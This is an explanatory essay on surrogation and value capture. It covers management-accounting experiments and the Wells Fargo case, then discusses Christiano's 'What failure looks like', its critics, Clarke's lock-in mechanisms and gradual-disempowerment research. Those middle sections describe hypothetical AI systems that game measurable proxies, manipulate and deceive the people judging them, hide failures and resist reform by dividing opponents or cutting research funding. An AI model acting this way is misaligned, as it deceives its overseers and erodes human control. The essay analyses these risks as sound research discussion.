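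Managers face a similar temptation to replace a hard question, such as whether customers are satisfied, with an easier one, such as what the survey score was. According to the NC State ERM Initiative, Harris and Tayler list three conditions for this substitution: the strategy is fairly abstract, the metric is objective and distinct, and the employee accepts the metric as a substitute for the strategy, at least subconsciously. The first two are common when outcomes are hard to observe. The third suggests a remedy, because people who stop to check an easy answer can still reject it.

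If this account is right, surrogation should save mental effort, and *Surrogation* found support for that. Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of it in the brain in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen, while participants processed phrases about measures and strategies. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active for measures than for strategies. Regions that respond less to concrete words were more active for strategies.

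That result fits the theory, but it is unsurprising that people find "survey score" more concrete than "delight the customer". The more useful finding is that greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. Black and colleagues take this as support for the idea that thinking harder can reduce surrogation. But the finding is a correlation, and people who are more careful or interested in the task might both take longer and surrogate less. An experimenter could test this idea by giving randomly chosen participants more time or a reason to think again.

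### Measures that managers can change

In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang tested whether a flexible measurement system would make managers think again. The managers made investment decisions about new products, with or without a flexible system, in a business environment that changed either faster or more slowly. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed faster and when the investments had opportunity costs, meaning that money spent on one was no longer available for another.

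A flexible system lets managers modify their measures as needs change. BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* gives the hypothetical example of a car maker that measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, a flexible system lets its managers add a measure of innovation in service. The three researchers think flexibility works by prompting managers to ask whether a measure is still appropriate, which reminds them that it is only a measure. Managers would have less reason to ask in a stable market, which may be why the benefit of flexibility depended on market change.

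Letting managers replace measures also carries a risk, because they can swap an embarrassing measure for a flattering one, as Cole might by redefining "safety" after a bad year. The experiment studied honest mistakes, and the researchers describe surrogation as an unconscious bias that sometimes leads good people to do the wrong thing. The results therefore give little guidance about managers who want to hide poor results.

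Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 senior and middle managers and found that executives intentionally designed dashboards to make operational managers surrogate, that is, treat the measures as the strategy. This can be sensible when the measure is close to the aim and the executives keep checking that it still is. For example, a warehouse supervisor who thinks only about correctly packed orders may do the job very well. But the approach fails if the executives also start treating the measures as the strategy.

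### Wells Fargo

The standard field case is Wells Fargo, an American bank that wanted long-term relationships with its customers and tracked cross-selling, the number of accounts each customer held. BusinessThink attributes the unauthorised opening of 3.5 million accounts to surrogation, though the bank's own 2017 review described the accounts as potentially unauthorised. Employees had sales quotas and bonuses for selling, and many people blame these incentives instead, as the NC State ERM Initiative acknowledges.

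Incentives better explain the behavior of the staff who opened the accounts. An employee who opens an account without telling the customer knows that the customer did not ask for it, and can hardly mistake it for a closer relationship. These employees resemble the New York officers who searched for low prices so they could downgrade a theft. The bank employees distorted the measure because their jobs depended on it, and would presumably have stopped if the quotas had been removed.

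Surrogation is more plausible among executives, who saw the totals and seldom met the customers. An executive who saw the number of accounts per customer rise and sincerely concluded that relationships were deepening would be in Boyd's position. But Wells Fargo accepted in a 2020 settlement with the US Justice Department that senior managers in its retail bank had known of the misconduct as early as 2002. Their continued pursuit of cross-selling looks more like Cole's behaviour, and also like that of people whose own careers depended on sales. Evidence of what they did in private, such as whether they asked how many of the new accounts customers ever used, would help to decide between these explanations.

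Wells Fargo clearly had bad incentives, and surrogation may also have played a part. The two may well have worked together, since quotas kept everybody's attention on the sales figure. The bank's recovery doesn't show whether surrogation was involved, because the bank made two changes and either could have helped. It abolished its sales quotas, and it now tracks several customer-focused measures, an approach supported by the experiments on pay.

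### What carries over to AI

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test for surrogation when an AI system supplies the measure or works to improve it. The nearest studies mostly concern people whose work an AI system evaluates. The American Accounting Association (2026) published abstracts of several that were presented at a January 2026 meeting of management accountants. Michele Fumagalli found that AI evaluators made employees less creative than human evaluators did, but only when the AI gave numerical scores and the evaluation affected rewards. Kyle Mao and colleagues found instead that people submitted more and better ideas when an AI system evaluated them. Neither study tested whether people came to confuse the score with good work.

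Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys ran an experiment in which an algorithm recommended performance ratings to managers. According to BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, managers who could choose whether to follow the algorithm did not simply adopt its ratings. Their wish to protect relationships at work brought back the bias that the algorithm was supposed to remove. Evidently, people can resist a machine's number when they have a motive to. A city official who reads that an AI system has cut reported crime has little motive to resist that figure, because it reflects well on both the official and the system.

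The older experiments also studied someone other than the principal, who matters most here. In Bentley's chess experiment, the boss was like a principal who can't see the real outcome, since no boss saw the board or learned who had won. But Bentley measured the bias of the employees, who could see the board. The mere-presence result is probably the most relevant to a principal, because the effect appears without a bonus and a principal may have no financial stake in the AI system's score. That result comes from short experiments on managers, though, and nobody knows how the effect would develop over years of reading the same dashboard.

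The known remedies may also work differently with an AI system. Using several measures seems to help a manager partly because they can give conflicting results, but a capable AI system that works on all of them might raise them all together. Flexible measures could help if the principal decides when to change them, but if the AI system proposes the replacements, it may favour ones on which it already does well. The 2013 finding suggests that the officials who first decided to aim for less crime would be less likely to confuse the measure with the goal than their successors, who inherit the system and its dashboard but took no part in that decision.

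A variation on the chess experiment could test some of this. An AI system would place the bets, and human bosses would judge it for several rounds by the material count alone before learning who had won each game. Bosses like Boyd would then lower their opinion of a system that had favoured material and lost, while bosses like Cole would still rate it highly.

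## Christiano's 2019 argument that AI delivers what we can measure

The surrogation experiments tested individual managers on one or a few measures. In March 2019 Christiano posted *What failure looks like*, an essay about what might happen if a whole society delegated its work to AI systems and judged them by measurable results. Part I, "You get what you measure", describes people slowly losing control as AI systems pursue measurable proxies for what people want. Part II describes AI systems that seek influence and eventually stop obeying.

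Both parts describe what Christiano thought would go wrong if researchers failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. In the discussion under the essay, he said his median outcome was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### The argument in five steps

Part I makes roughly the following argument.

1. Trial and error works well on goals that people can measure over short periods, and badly on other goals.
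2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can search through a huge number of strategies and keep whichever scores best.
3. Institutions will try to use this power by giving AI systems proxies for what people care about.
4. As the systems get better at raising the proxies, the proxies come apart from what people care about.
5. People will repair the proxies for a while, but the work eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning. Trial and error then takes over the repairs too, and people judge the repairs by measurable results.

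Christiano concludes that easily measured goals would end up determining society's direction, in place of human intentions.

To illustrate the first step, Christiano imagines someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. This person can try many ways of persuading Bob and see which ones work. If they instead want to help Bob figure out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, each trial would take years, so they have to understand why their advice would help him. Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way. The examples in the last column are invented.

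| Easier to measure | Harder to measure | How the first could improve alone |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them figure out what is true | They hear only one side |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge | They get a confident but wrong answer |
| Raising their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life | They learn to expect less |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime | Residents stop calling the police |
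| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their effective control over resources | They own shares that they cannot sell |

In the first three pairs, the easier goal concerns the mind of the person the AI system is supposed to help, or what that person says about it, so the system can raise its score by changing the person who judges it. This makes the principal's own standard more likely to change than in the police example, where the system mostly affects residents.

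To illustrate the fifth step, suppose that Ames, the official who checks the AI system's figures, notices that residents are reporting fewer of the offences they suffer. She adds a survey of victims to the system's target. The system then finds ways to improve the survey results without reducing crime, so she changes the survey, and this repeats for several rounds. Eventually the measures become so complicated that she asks a second AI system to design them. She still has to judge the second system's work, and if she keeps whichever design most satisfies the city council, the council's satisfaction becomes the new proxy.

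The body count and New York's crime figures already illustrate the third and fourth steps, and researchers have since built formal models of the fourth. Most of what is new about AI is in the second and fifth steps, which were both forecasts. The conclusion depends heavily on the fifth, because without it people like Ames could keep correcting the proxies for as long as they wanted.

### Deception, coercion and changed standards

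Christiano gives four cases in which proxies stop matching what people want. He does not say whether the people in them are wrong about the facts, like Boyd, or have changed their standard of success, like Cole.

The investors are the clearest case of deception. They own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an impact. They still want that impact and, like Boyd, would be upset to learn the truth.

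In Christiano's example, the police reduce complaints and raise people's reported sense of security, eventually by creating a false sense of security, hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. A resident who feels safe because the police have hidden their failures is wrong about the facts, while one who stays silent out of fear knows that something is wrong. Neither has changed their standard. Better information would help the first resident, but the second needs protection from the police.

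In Christiano's scenario, corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, but eventually make most of that profit by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Society lets companies pursue profit because this usually serves customers, so for society profit is a proxy for that benefit. Shareholders may have wanted profit itself all along. Manipulation could lead one customer to believe falsely that a medicine works, while another might come to want something they would once have thought worthless.

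Of Christiano's examples, only legislation clearly includes a change of standard. He expects that laws that only seem to help people will succeed by weakening our ability to perceive problems and by spreading convincing stories about "where the world is going and what's important". A false story about where the world is going produces people like Boyd, while a story about what is important could produce people like Cole, who would be content with the world even after accepting an accurate account of it.

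Society's goals could also change without anybody changing their mind. In a later exchange, Christiano argued that organisations with easily measured goals tend to be more successful, so they gain a growing share of resources. Suppose that two firms start out the same size. One pursues only sales and grows by 10% a year, while the other also tries to make products that help people and grows by 5%. After 30 years, the first firm has about 80% of their combined business. Far more of the economy now serves the first firm's goal, even though the staff of both firms may have kept their original values.

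Rewards matter more here than people's private beliefs, as they did with the body count in Vietnam. The essay therefore makes a stronger case that institutions will pursue proxies than that individuals will come to value them.

### Why people might never agree that something went wrong

Christiano thinks there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. The public would have a vague sense that something was wrong, and might support badly aimed reforms. A country that slowed AI down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. It would also look worse than they did, because AI systems elsewhere would be working, among other things, to make their countries appear prosperous.

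Intellectual elites would be unsure too, because people really would be getting richer for a while. The forces taking control away from humans would look much like corporate lobbying, which people already live with. People would have reasonable arguments about whether the purposes of AI systems were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

Slow change makes agreement even harder. If the share of offences that residents report in the invented city fell by one percentage point a month, the whole drop would take 20 months, and no single month's decline would look alarming. Critics of the essay expect people to notice and fix small failures like these before they add up.

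One trustworthy survey could still make officials like Boyd agree quite suddenly, but it would not persuade those like Cole. Christiano's own reasons mostly concern confusion and real disagreement about values, and he doesn't distinguish these from a change of standard.

Christiano's prediction is hard to test. He expects that people would not agree that something had gone wrong, but they would also not agree if nothing had gone wrong, so the lack of agreement is not evidence for his account. Someone would have to observe the outcomes directly to tell which was the case.

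### Shulman on half-aligned worlds

In the comments under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that the essay gave readers the wrong idea of how its scenarios end. A Vox article had described Part I as a future in which humans become irrelevant but survive. Shulman thought that AI systems in these scenarios would eventually control the world's military forces and that humanity would be unable to fight back.

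Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication and that Part I was "misleading" in one respect. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before a period of extremely fast technological change, so the stage in which humans can no longer steer society might look brief to an onlooker. He later suggested it could last about a year. He had focused on that stage because he thought it contained the last chances to prevent disaster.

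Shulman then argued that the intermediate stage would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely undo problems such as Facebook manipulating users to get more clicks. If they had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He expected the world to end up at one of these extremes, though he could imagine some countries keeping control of their AI while others lost it.

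Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to improve alignment. The plan would work best if people could check the systems' solutions, but if they could, supervising AI would already be fairly easy. The outcome of alignment research can itself be hard to see, since a proposed solution may look good to people who lack the expertise to find its flaws.

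Shulman's hopeful extreme also depends on what people want. Officials like Cole would see nothing to fix, so the argument is a strong reply to the worry that the world will be full of deceived people, but a weaker reply to the worry that the people in charge will have adopted the proxy as their goal.

A short intermediate stage would leave less time for standards to change. Bentley's chess players changed how they bet within ten positions, but a change like Cole's would presumably take longer. However, it could begin years before AI becomes dangerous, as officials get used to judging weaker systems by their dashboards.

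Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more optimistic and somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default. He thought Christiano's story assumed human reasoning would stay as it is, but that people could use increasingly capable AI to reason better. Christiano had been working on ways to do this. How much it would help depends on whether people use AI to test their beliefs or to feel more certain of them, a distinction on Christiano's own list.

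### Three objections from 2019

In December 2019, a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong raised three objections to Part I. The first was that people apply new methods widely, soon notice where they fail, and stop using them there. The critic's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to problems with many linear constraints. Dantzig later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

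One reply was that Dantzig's algorithm only made recommendations, which he could ignore, while the systems in Part I would act with some autonomy and could do unexpected things before anyone realised. Another was that Part I describes a world in which AI is responsible for most of the economy, which has no good precedent.

Dantzig could also see the problem as soon as he read the plan. If the recommended diet had looked normal but damaged his heart over thirty years, he might have followed it to the end. The story is therefore reassuring about visibly absurd results, but it offers little evidence about outcomes people can't see.

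The second objection was that Part I should have been visible by 2019, since companies were already using a lot of machine learning. Defenders replied that AI still had very little economic effect. They also cited biased algorithms, since fairness is hard to measure, and social media as examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can raise its score by making users more predictable, and that people with extreme views are easier to predict. On this account, the algorithm changes what people want. But the principal here is the social media company, whose goal may have been clicks from the start, so the example shows a change in users and not in the principal.

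The third objection was that there was no reason to single out measurability over machine learning's other limitations. In 2019 machine learning also needed huge datasets and was weak at reasoning about causes, and either weakness could be the basis for a story of decline. The best reply was that researchers would probably overcome these other limitations, while the difficulty of getting AI to do what people mean, rather than what they can measure, seemed most likely to remain. This reply is a judgement about future research, and if it is wrong, the second step of Christiano's argument is much weaker.

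### Ngo's reading and its retraction

In January 2021 Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, criticised Part I at greater length. He read it as a warning about narrow AI tools that lack goals of their own but become harmful because competition forces everyone to use them. He doubted that such tools could do what Christiano described. To stop surveys from exposing police failures, for instance, a system would have to make long-term plans and overcome human opposition. But a system that general could probably also learn to pursue a vague goal, as people do when they follow instructions.

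Ngo also doubted the competitive pressure. The largest technology companies had huge cash reserves, and governments already regulated finance, health care and education heavily. He thought innovation drove the economy more than the pursuit of measurable targets did, and innovation is hard to measure.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrow AI. He said the systems in Part I might understand the world very well, and that humans do the trial and error, choosing among systems by their results because they don't understand how the systems work. He assumed that measurable goals would become even easier to pursue relative to other goals, not that competition would get stronger. Ngo then added a note to his post saying that he seemed to have misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed that section. He told Christiano that he was much more sympathetic to the argument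 as he now understood it.

Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about what AI systems would learn from training. Ngo thought that a system trained on a wide range of instructions might well learn to follow instructions. Christiano thought it could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two kinds of system would behave alike when the person can judge the result, but might behave very differently when the person can't.

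Ngo also distinguished measurements that are easy enough for developers to use millions of times in training from those they use to judge a system after releasing it. He expected people to spend far more effort on each of the later evaluations, perhaps with whole academic disciplines studying the effects of the most powerful systems. An AI system that had never trained on these evaluations would have had little chance to learn how to game them. In the police example, a system trained on weekly reports might not have learned how to influence an annual survey of victims.

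Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two kinds of measurement, because developers would look for systems that also did well on the expensive one. If the city tried ten patrol systems and kept the one with the best survey results, it would be selecting for survey results too. He stressed that even the best available measurement differs from what people want. Neither he nor Ngo claimed to know how systems would generalise from their training, and Christiano regarded the question as wide open.

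### How this differs from ordinary failure

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or current events. He thought society was already bad at achieving anything it could not measure quickly, and that machine learning had made this much worse. Tobias Baumann, who researches long-term risks, pointed out that people in organisations already often optimise for what is easy to measure. He saw no clear reason to expect advanced AI to make the problem worse, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals.

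Christiano answered that machine learning mostly means trying things and doing more of what works, or choosing whatever a model predicts will work. He agreed that advanced AI need not be better at easily measured goals, and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. In the essay, he presents AI as amplifying tendencies that institutions already have.

The main difference is whether anyone can still correct the failure. The American public and Congress could turn against the war in Vietnam even while commanders inflated their counts, and regulators could punish Wells Fargo after its managers tolerated false accounts for years. In both cases, the people who forced a change worked outside the organisation and had their own sources of information. Christiano imagines a society in which the voters, regulators and investors who might correct a failing organisation also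 depend on AI systems with measurable goals.

### Clarke's five mechanisms of lock-in

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) asked why people might be unable to get out of a bad state of affairs that would otherwise be temporary, and described five mechanisms that could lead to lock-in.

The first is short-term incentives. A company or government that avoids AI systems with bad proxies may lose customers or elections to a rival that uses them, so each has reason to continue even if all would be better off stopping. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that a predictive algorithm is doing harm but cannot easily give it up, because reported crime would rise and damage the chief's career.

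In the comments, Shah questioned Clarke's assumption that the algorithm was worse than the alternative, since people might choose it on reflection, despite its bias, if it reduced crime and costs. Clarke accepted the point but added that each such choice could entrench the use of similar algorithms, which would matter more once those algorithms were more powerful.

The second mechanism is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions. The third is the ambiguity that Christiano described. Clarke adds that this favours the systems, because their defenders can cite rising numbers while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

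Dependency comes fourth. Clarke compares AI with electricity, which people would be very unlikely to give up even if new research suggested it would make the distant future worse. People would also lose skills, because a society whose doctors and lawyers were mostly AI systems would probably close many of its medical and law schools.

The last mechanism is opposition from the AI systems. Any reform would lower the scores they are trying to raise, so sufficiently general systems might resist it, for instance by dividing their opponents or cutting off research funding. More limited systems might only mislead people about how things are going. Clarke also suggests that AI systems could eventually manipulate human values, citing Russell's claim about social media. This is the only one of the five mechanisms that explicitly involves a change in what people want, and the other four could trap people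 whose standards haven't changed.

The closest historical precedent Clarke gives is the British colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales left Māori as a whole worse off. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and settlers used land like this to gain more influence.

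The situation was ambiguous at first because trade made Māori richer and most early contact was peaceful. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it and fought wars to keep control.

New Zealand is a good precedent for people losing control through a series of trades that each made sense. But it is a poor precedent for goal substitution, because Māori did not come to regard guns and tools as the purpose of their society, and many fought to keep their land. The British also had their own plans, while the AI systems in Part I may only be pursuing the targets people gave them. Clarke saw the historical cases as cautious support for the possibility of lock-in and called them far from decisive.

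Shah thought the fourth and fifth mechanisms, dependency and opposition, were the reasons he would expect lock-in, and that the other three were relevant but less important. His ranking makes sense for a permanent loss of control. A new law can change incentives or restrain lobbyists, and better evidence can settle some disagreements, but a society that cannot function without its AI systems has few ways to regain control. He also found the New Zealand comparison surprisingly close, although Clarke does not list dependency among the mechanisms at work there.

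It is unclear how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke's possibilities range from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people correct the proxies along the way and the results capture much of what they value. One defender of Part I pictured everyone leading a great life but having little control over the future, and said that none of about six colleagues shared that picture.

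### How likely researchers thought it was

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. They received 75 replies and published a summary in June 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential) and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. One scenario was Part I, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.

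The five named scenarios were Part I of Christiano's essay, Part II, a single AI system taking over, war and deliberate misuse. Their median probabilities all lay between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that respondents put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, so someone who held both median views would give Part I a chance of about 1%.

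Individual answers varied widely around these averages. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, yet most respondents thought at least three of the scenarios were unlikely. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

The respondents all worked on AI safety or governance, so they were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. The survey also excluded cases in which Part I led to one of the two kinds of AI takeover, although Christiano had said that the problems in his two parts would interact. And it doesn't estimate how likely goal substitution is, because its question was about losing influence over the future, which could happen to people whose goals hadn't changed.

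### Gradual disempowerment, 2025 to 2026

In 2019 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gave some reasons for cautious optimism in the comments on Christiano's essay. He suggested that human values might be complicated combinations of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case good enough proxies could represent them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper with Kulveit as lead author, argues that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that society depends on.

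The paper extends the argument from proxies to institutions' incentives. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have practical reasons to keep people reasonably healthy and content. If AI systems do most of the work, institutions lose some of those reasons. Familiar measures could then become less informative even if nobody tries to game them. National income, for example, is informative about ordinary people's lives partly because they earn much of it, and would be less so if machines produced most goods for other machines.

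On this view, solving intent alignment might not be enough, a worry Clarke had already mentioned in 2020. Each AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while the competing owners produced a world that none of them wanted. Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that the future may depend both on preventing AI systems from pursuing hostile goals and on keeping society's development guided by human values and preferences.

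However, preferences can also change. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes culture, alongside the economy and the state, among the systems over which people could lose influence. It argues that cultural change affects how people behave as consumers and citizens. People learn what to want partly from stories, friends and advisers, and AI systems could supply more of all three. The argument can therefore extend to people's standards as well as their beliefs. Christiano had only touched on standards in his remark about what is important.

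It also makes the conclusion harder to apply. A society full of people like Cole could follow its citizens' preferences perfectly and still have as much crime as before. To explain what was wrong, one would need to ask how the citizens formed those preferences and whether they had ever compared the new goal with the old one. The argument is mainly conceptual, and *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research and data collection.

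*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event. In its version of gradual disempowerment, AI displaces human workers until people cannot afford basic necessities. This could happen without anyone mistaking a measure for a goal, and it would be hard to overlook because people who can't afford food know something has gone wrong. A slow change can therefore become obvious even without a defining event, so Christiano's claim that people may never agree needs the further assumption that the harm is hard to see or that standards have changed.

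*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the 2025 scenarios of Kulveit's group and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to question because AI development depends on power stations, chip factories and functioning governments. If institutions decayed badly enough, progress in AI might stall too. A defender of the scenarios could answer that AI systems would by then be running the factories.

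An interruption could also change people's standards. If the patrol system in the invented city failed for six months, officers would have to go back to deciding for themselves where to patrol, and would meet residents who had given up calling the police. Boyd would probably learn that crime had not fallen. Cole might remember why the city had wanted fewer reports, or she might just wait for the system to come back.

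## What is lost when a proxy takes over, 2020 to 2026

Cole, the official who now uses "safety" to mean few reports, is content with her work and can justify every decision with a number, so it is not obvious that she has lost anything. Nguyen argues that people who adopt a metric as their goal give up deciding what to value. Computer scientists and decision theorists have asked the more practical question of when pursuing a proxy leaves people with less of what they originally wanted.

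### Nguyen's account of value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's tour of Europe with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits. The friends turned down operas because sitting all evening added too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. The Fitbits gave them a clear number for steps, but they had no comparable measure for an opera or a dinner.

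On his definition, value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or quantified.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant area.

The agent can be a person or a group, and may have agreed to the capture. The word "unmodified" matters because nearly everyone first gets their values from other people. A friend taught Nguyen to enjoy jazz, but he then found out for himself what moved him in it, so he does not count this as capture.

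Some people had worked out their values before a metric replaced them, while others were still working them out and took the metric as a shortcut. Cole belongs with the first group if she once cared about actual offences. A successor who arrives five years later and learns what the job is for from the dashboard would belong with the second. When such a successor takes over from an official like Ames, the city's standard of success changes even if nobody changes their mind.

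Nguyen also distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they describe them as before but apply the metric. A scholar may say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each article by how often it is cited and write the next one to resemble those that did well. Cole could likewise sincerely tell the council that she wants safe streets. The change would show in how she judged particular months, but not in her answers to a questionnaire about her values.

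Controlled use of a proxy differs from letting it take over because the person still decides by the fuller goal. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a step count for a few months, then keep, change or drop the target depending on whether her body feels better. A student who hopes to work for immigration reform might want to attend a highly ranked law school for the influence it brings, but choose a lower-ranked one that offers better training in activism.

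Boyd, who is only mistaken about the facts, is harder to classify. He never checks the figure, so he bases every judgement on it alone. Since Nguyen's third condition concerns what dominates a person's reasoning, Boyd may well count as captured. Value capture is therefore a wider category than goal substitution and includes some people who need only better information.

### Law school rankings and the Human Development Index

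Nguyen's main evidence comes from *Engines of Anxiety*, a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. They report that before the rankings, applicants read about a school's mission, visited it and talked to people, and often asked themselves what they wanted from a legal career as they chose. Some schools concentrated on research, and others on corporate law or serving local communities. The ranking depends mostly on the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that kept a mission that the formula didn't measure fell in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually gave up their original missions.

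Nguyen allows that the schools may simply have faced bad incentives, because administrators had to follow the rankings whatever they personally valued. But many law schools did change their goals, judging by what they fund and reward, even if their deans regretted it.

Students are his clearer example of capture. Some chose schools by rank because employers care about rank. But Espeland and Sauder concluded from applicants' online discussions that most seemed to care about the ranking itself. They assumed that the goal was to get into the best school and that the ranking determined which school that was. People who discuss their applications online may care about rankings more than other applicants do. Some applicants may also have believed that a high rank meant better teaching, a factual mistake like Boyd's. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to see which school applicants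 chose after learning that a lower-ranked one would teach them better and serve their careers equally well.

The Human Development Index is better evidence that a number can become a goal without a reward. The United Nations publishes the index to compare quality of life across countries. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, the committee that produced the ranking released it with a long report on the subject's complexity and said the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report, and governments around the world became very keen to move up the list, although they would get no concrete reward for doing so.

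This fits the accounting experiments in which a measure encouraged surrogation even when it did not affect pay. But prestige is a kind of reward, and a minister who celebrates a rise of five places may be thinking of the next election. The fate of the report also suggests that adding a page of caveats to an AI system's dashboard may not protect its users.

### Why Nguyen thinks outsourcing values is costly

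Nguyen compares value capture to outsourcing, in which a customer gets a standard product quickly but gives up having one made to measure. He argues that people who take part in forming their values end up with values that suit them better. He does not claim that value capture is always wrong, and he leaves open whether losing control over one's values is bad in itself.

Nguyen's argument relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that people learn what to value partly by trial. They take up a goal, live with it for a while, and notice whether they feel absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and did them as delicately as he could, and his trips left him happy and rested. A climber who let the scale decide what counted as success would ignore the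 misery, or treat it as a reason to train harder.

Institutions cannot let everyone adjust a metric in this way because, as Scott observed, they need standard measures. The historian Theodore Porter gives the example of the hide, an old English unit equal to the amount of land an average family needed to live on. A hide in a fertile valley was smaller than a hide in a desert. A king who gave each soldier one hide would have treated them fairly, but only local people could tell him how large each hide should be. Acres are much easier to administer from a distance, although two ten-acre farms may support very different numbers of people.

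Nguyen argues from this history that choosing better metrics would not solve the problem. Even an improved law school ranking must apply one formula to every school and applicant. The same features that make a number useful to a large institution make it a poor personal value. He suggests that people adopt such numbers anyway, partly because they tend to trust whatever is easy to understand. A shared score also saves them from having to explain what they care about and why.

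The argument applies less directly to an official who acts for other people. Nguyen himself felt the misery of climbing for grades, but the unreported burglaries harm the residents rather than Cole. Her own experience is of falling reports and a satisfied council, so she would conclude that her goal suited her very well. Millgram's kind of feedback can correct her only if she learns about residents' experience from something other than the number of times they call the police.

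### The case for choosing a metric

Nguyen acknowledges that people often choose to be captured. They buy a step counter or use Duolingo, a language app that awards points, because they expect the score to help them do something they already want to do. The game designer Jane McGonigal argues that scores can make monotonous tasks fun. Someone who has failed to exercise for years and now walks every day seems to have gained control over her life.

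Nguyen replies that consent does not improve the fit between a person and a metric. He compares adopting a metric to clicking "accept" on a software licence, which the customer can take or leave but cannot edit. Consent at the start also may not cover what happens later. He has heard many people say that they began wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and realised years afterwards that they had forgotten the larger goal. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, and many people presumably lose interest in the Fitbit instead.

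Motivation is a weaker reason to care about a score when someone else does the work. A score helps a walker by motivating her to get up and walk. The AI system that directs patrols in the invented city needs no encouragement from Cole, so her attachment to the figure doesn't improve its performance.

Coordination is a stronger reason to adopt measurable targets. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalised form, how the humanities departments at his university united against budget cuts. They agreed to seek 5% more faculty positions quickly and, over a longer period, a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to ask for creative work and more varied intellectual interests, but the group had no way to track these as its representatives changed from year to year. He calls this "value swamping", because the members chose the targets themselves and still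 lost the values they could not easily share. He thinks the loss is worth accepting for projects such as cutting carbon emissions or vaccinating a population, and recommends that people keep other values at the level of a town, a family or a single person.

A city also needs figures that its council, police and newspapers can all discuss. But officials can use a shared figure to coordinate without accepting it as their own standard. Ames, for example, presents the monthly number and then asks what it leaves out.

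### What *The Score* adds

Nguyen presented the argument to general readers in *The Score* (Penguin, 2026). The definition has hardly changed, and Henderson sets it out in the same three steps in *The games we want to be playing*. The book adds material on who controls a score, drawn from Nguyen's earlier work on games.

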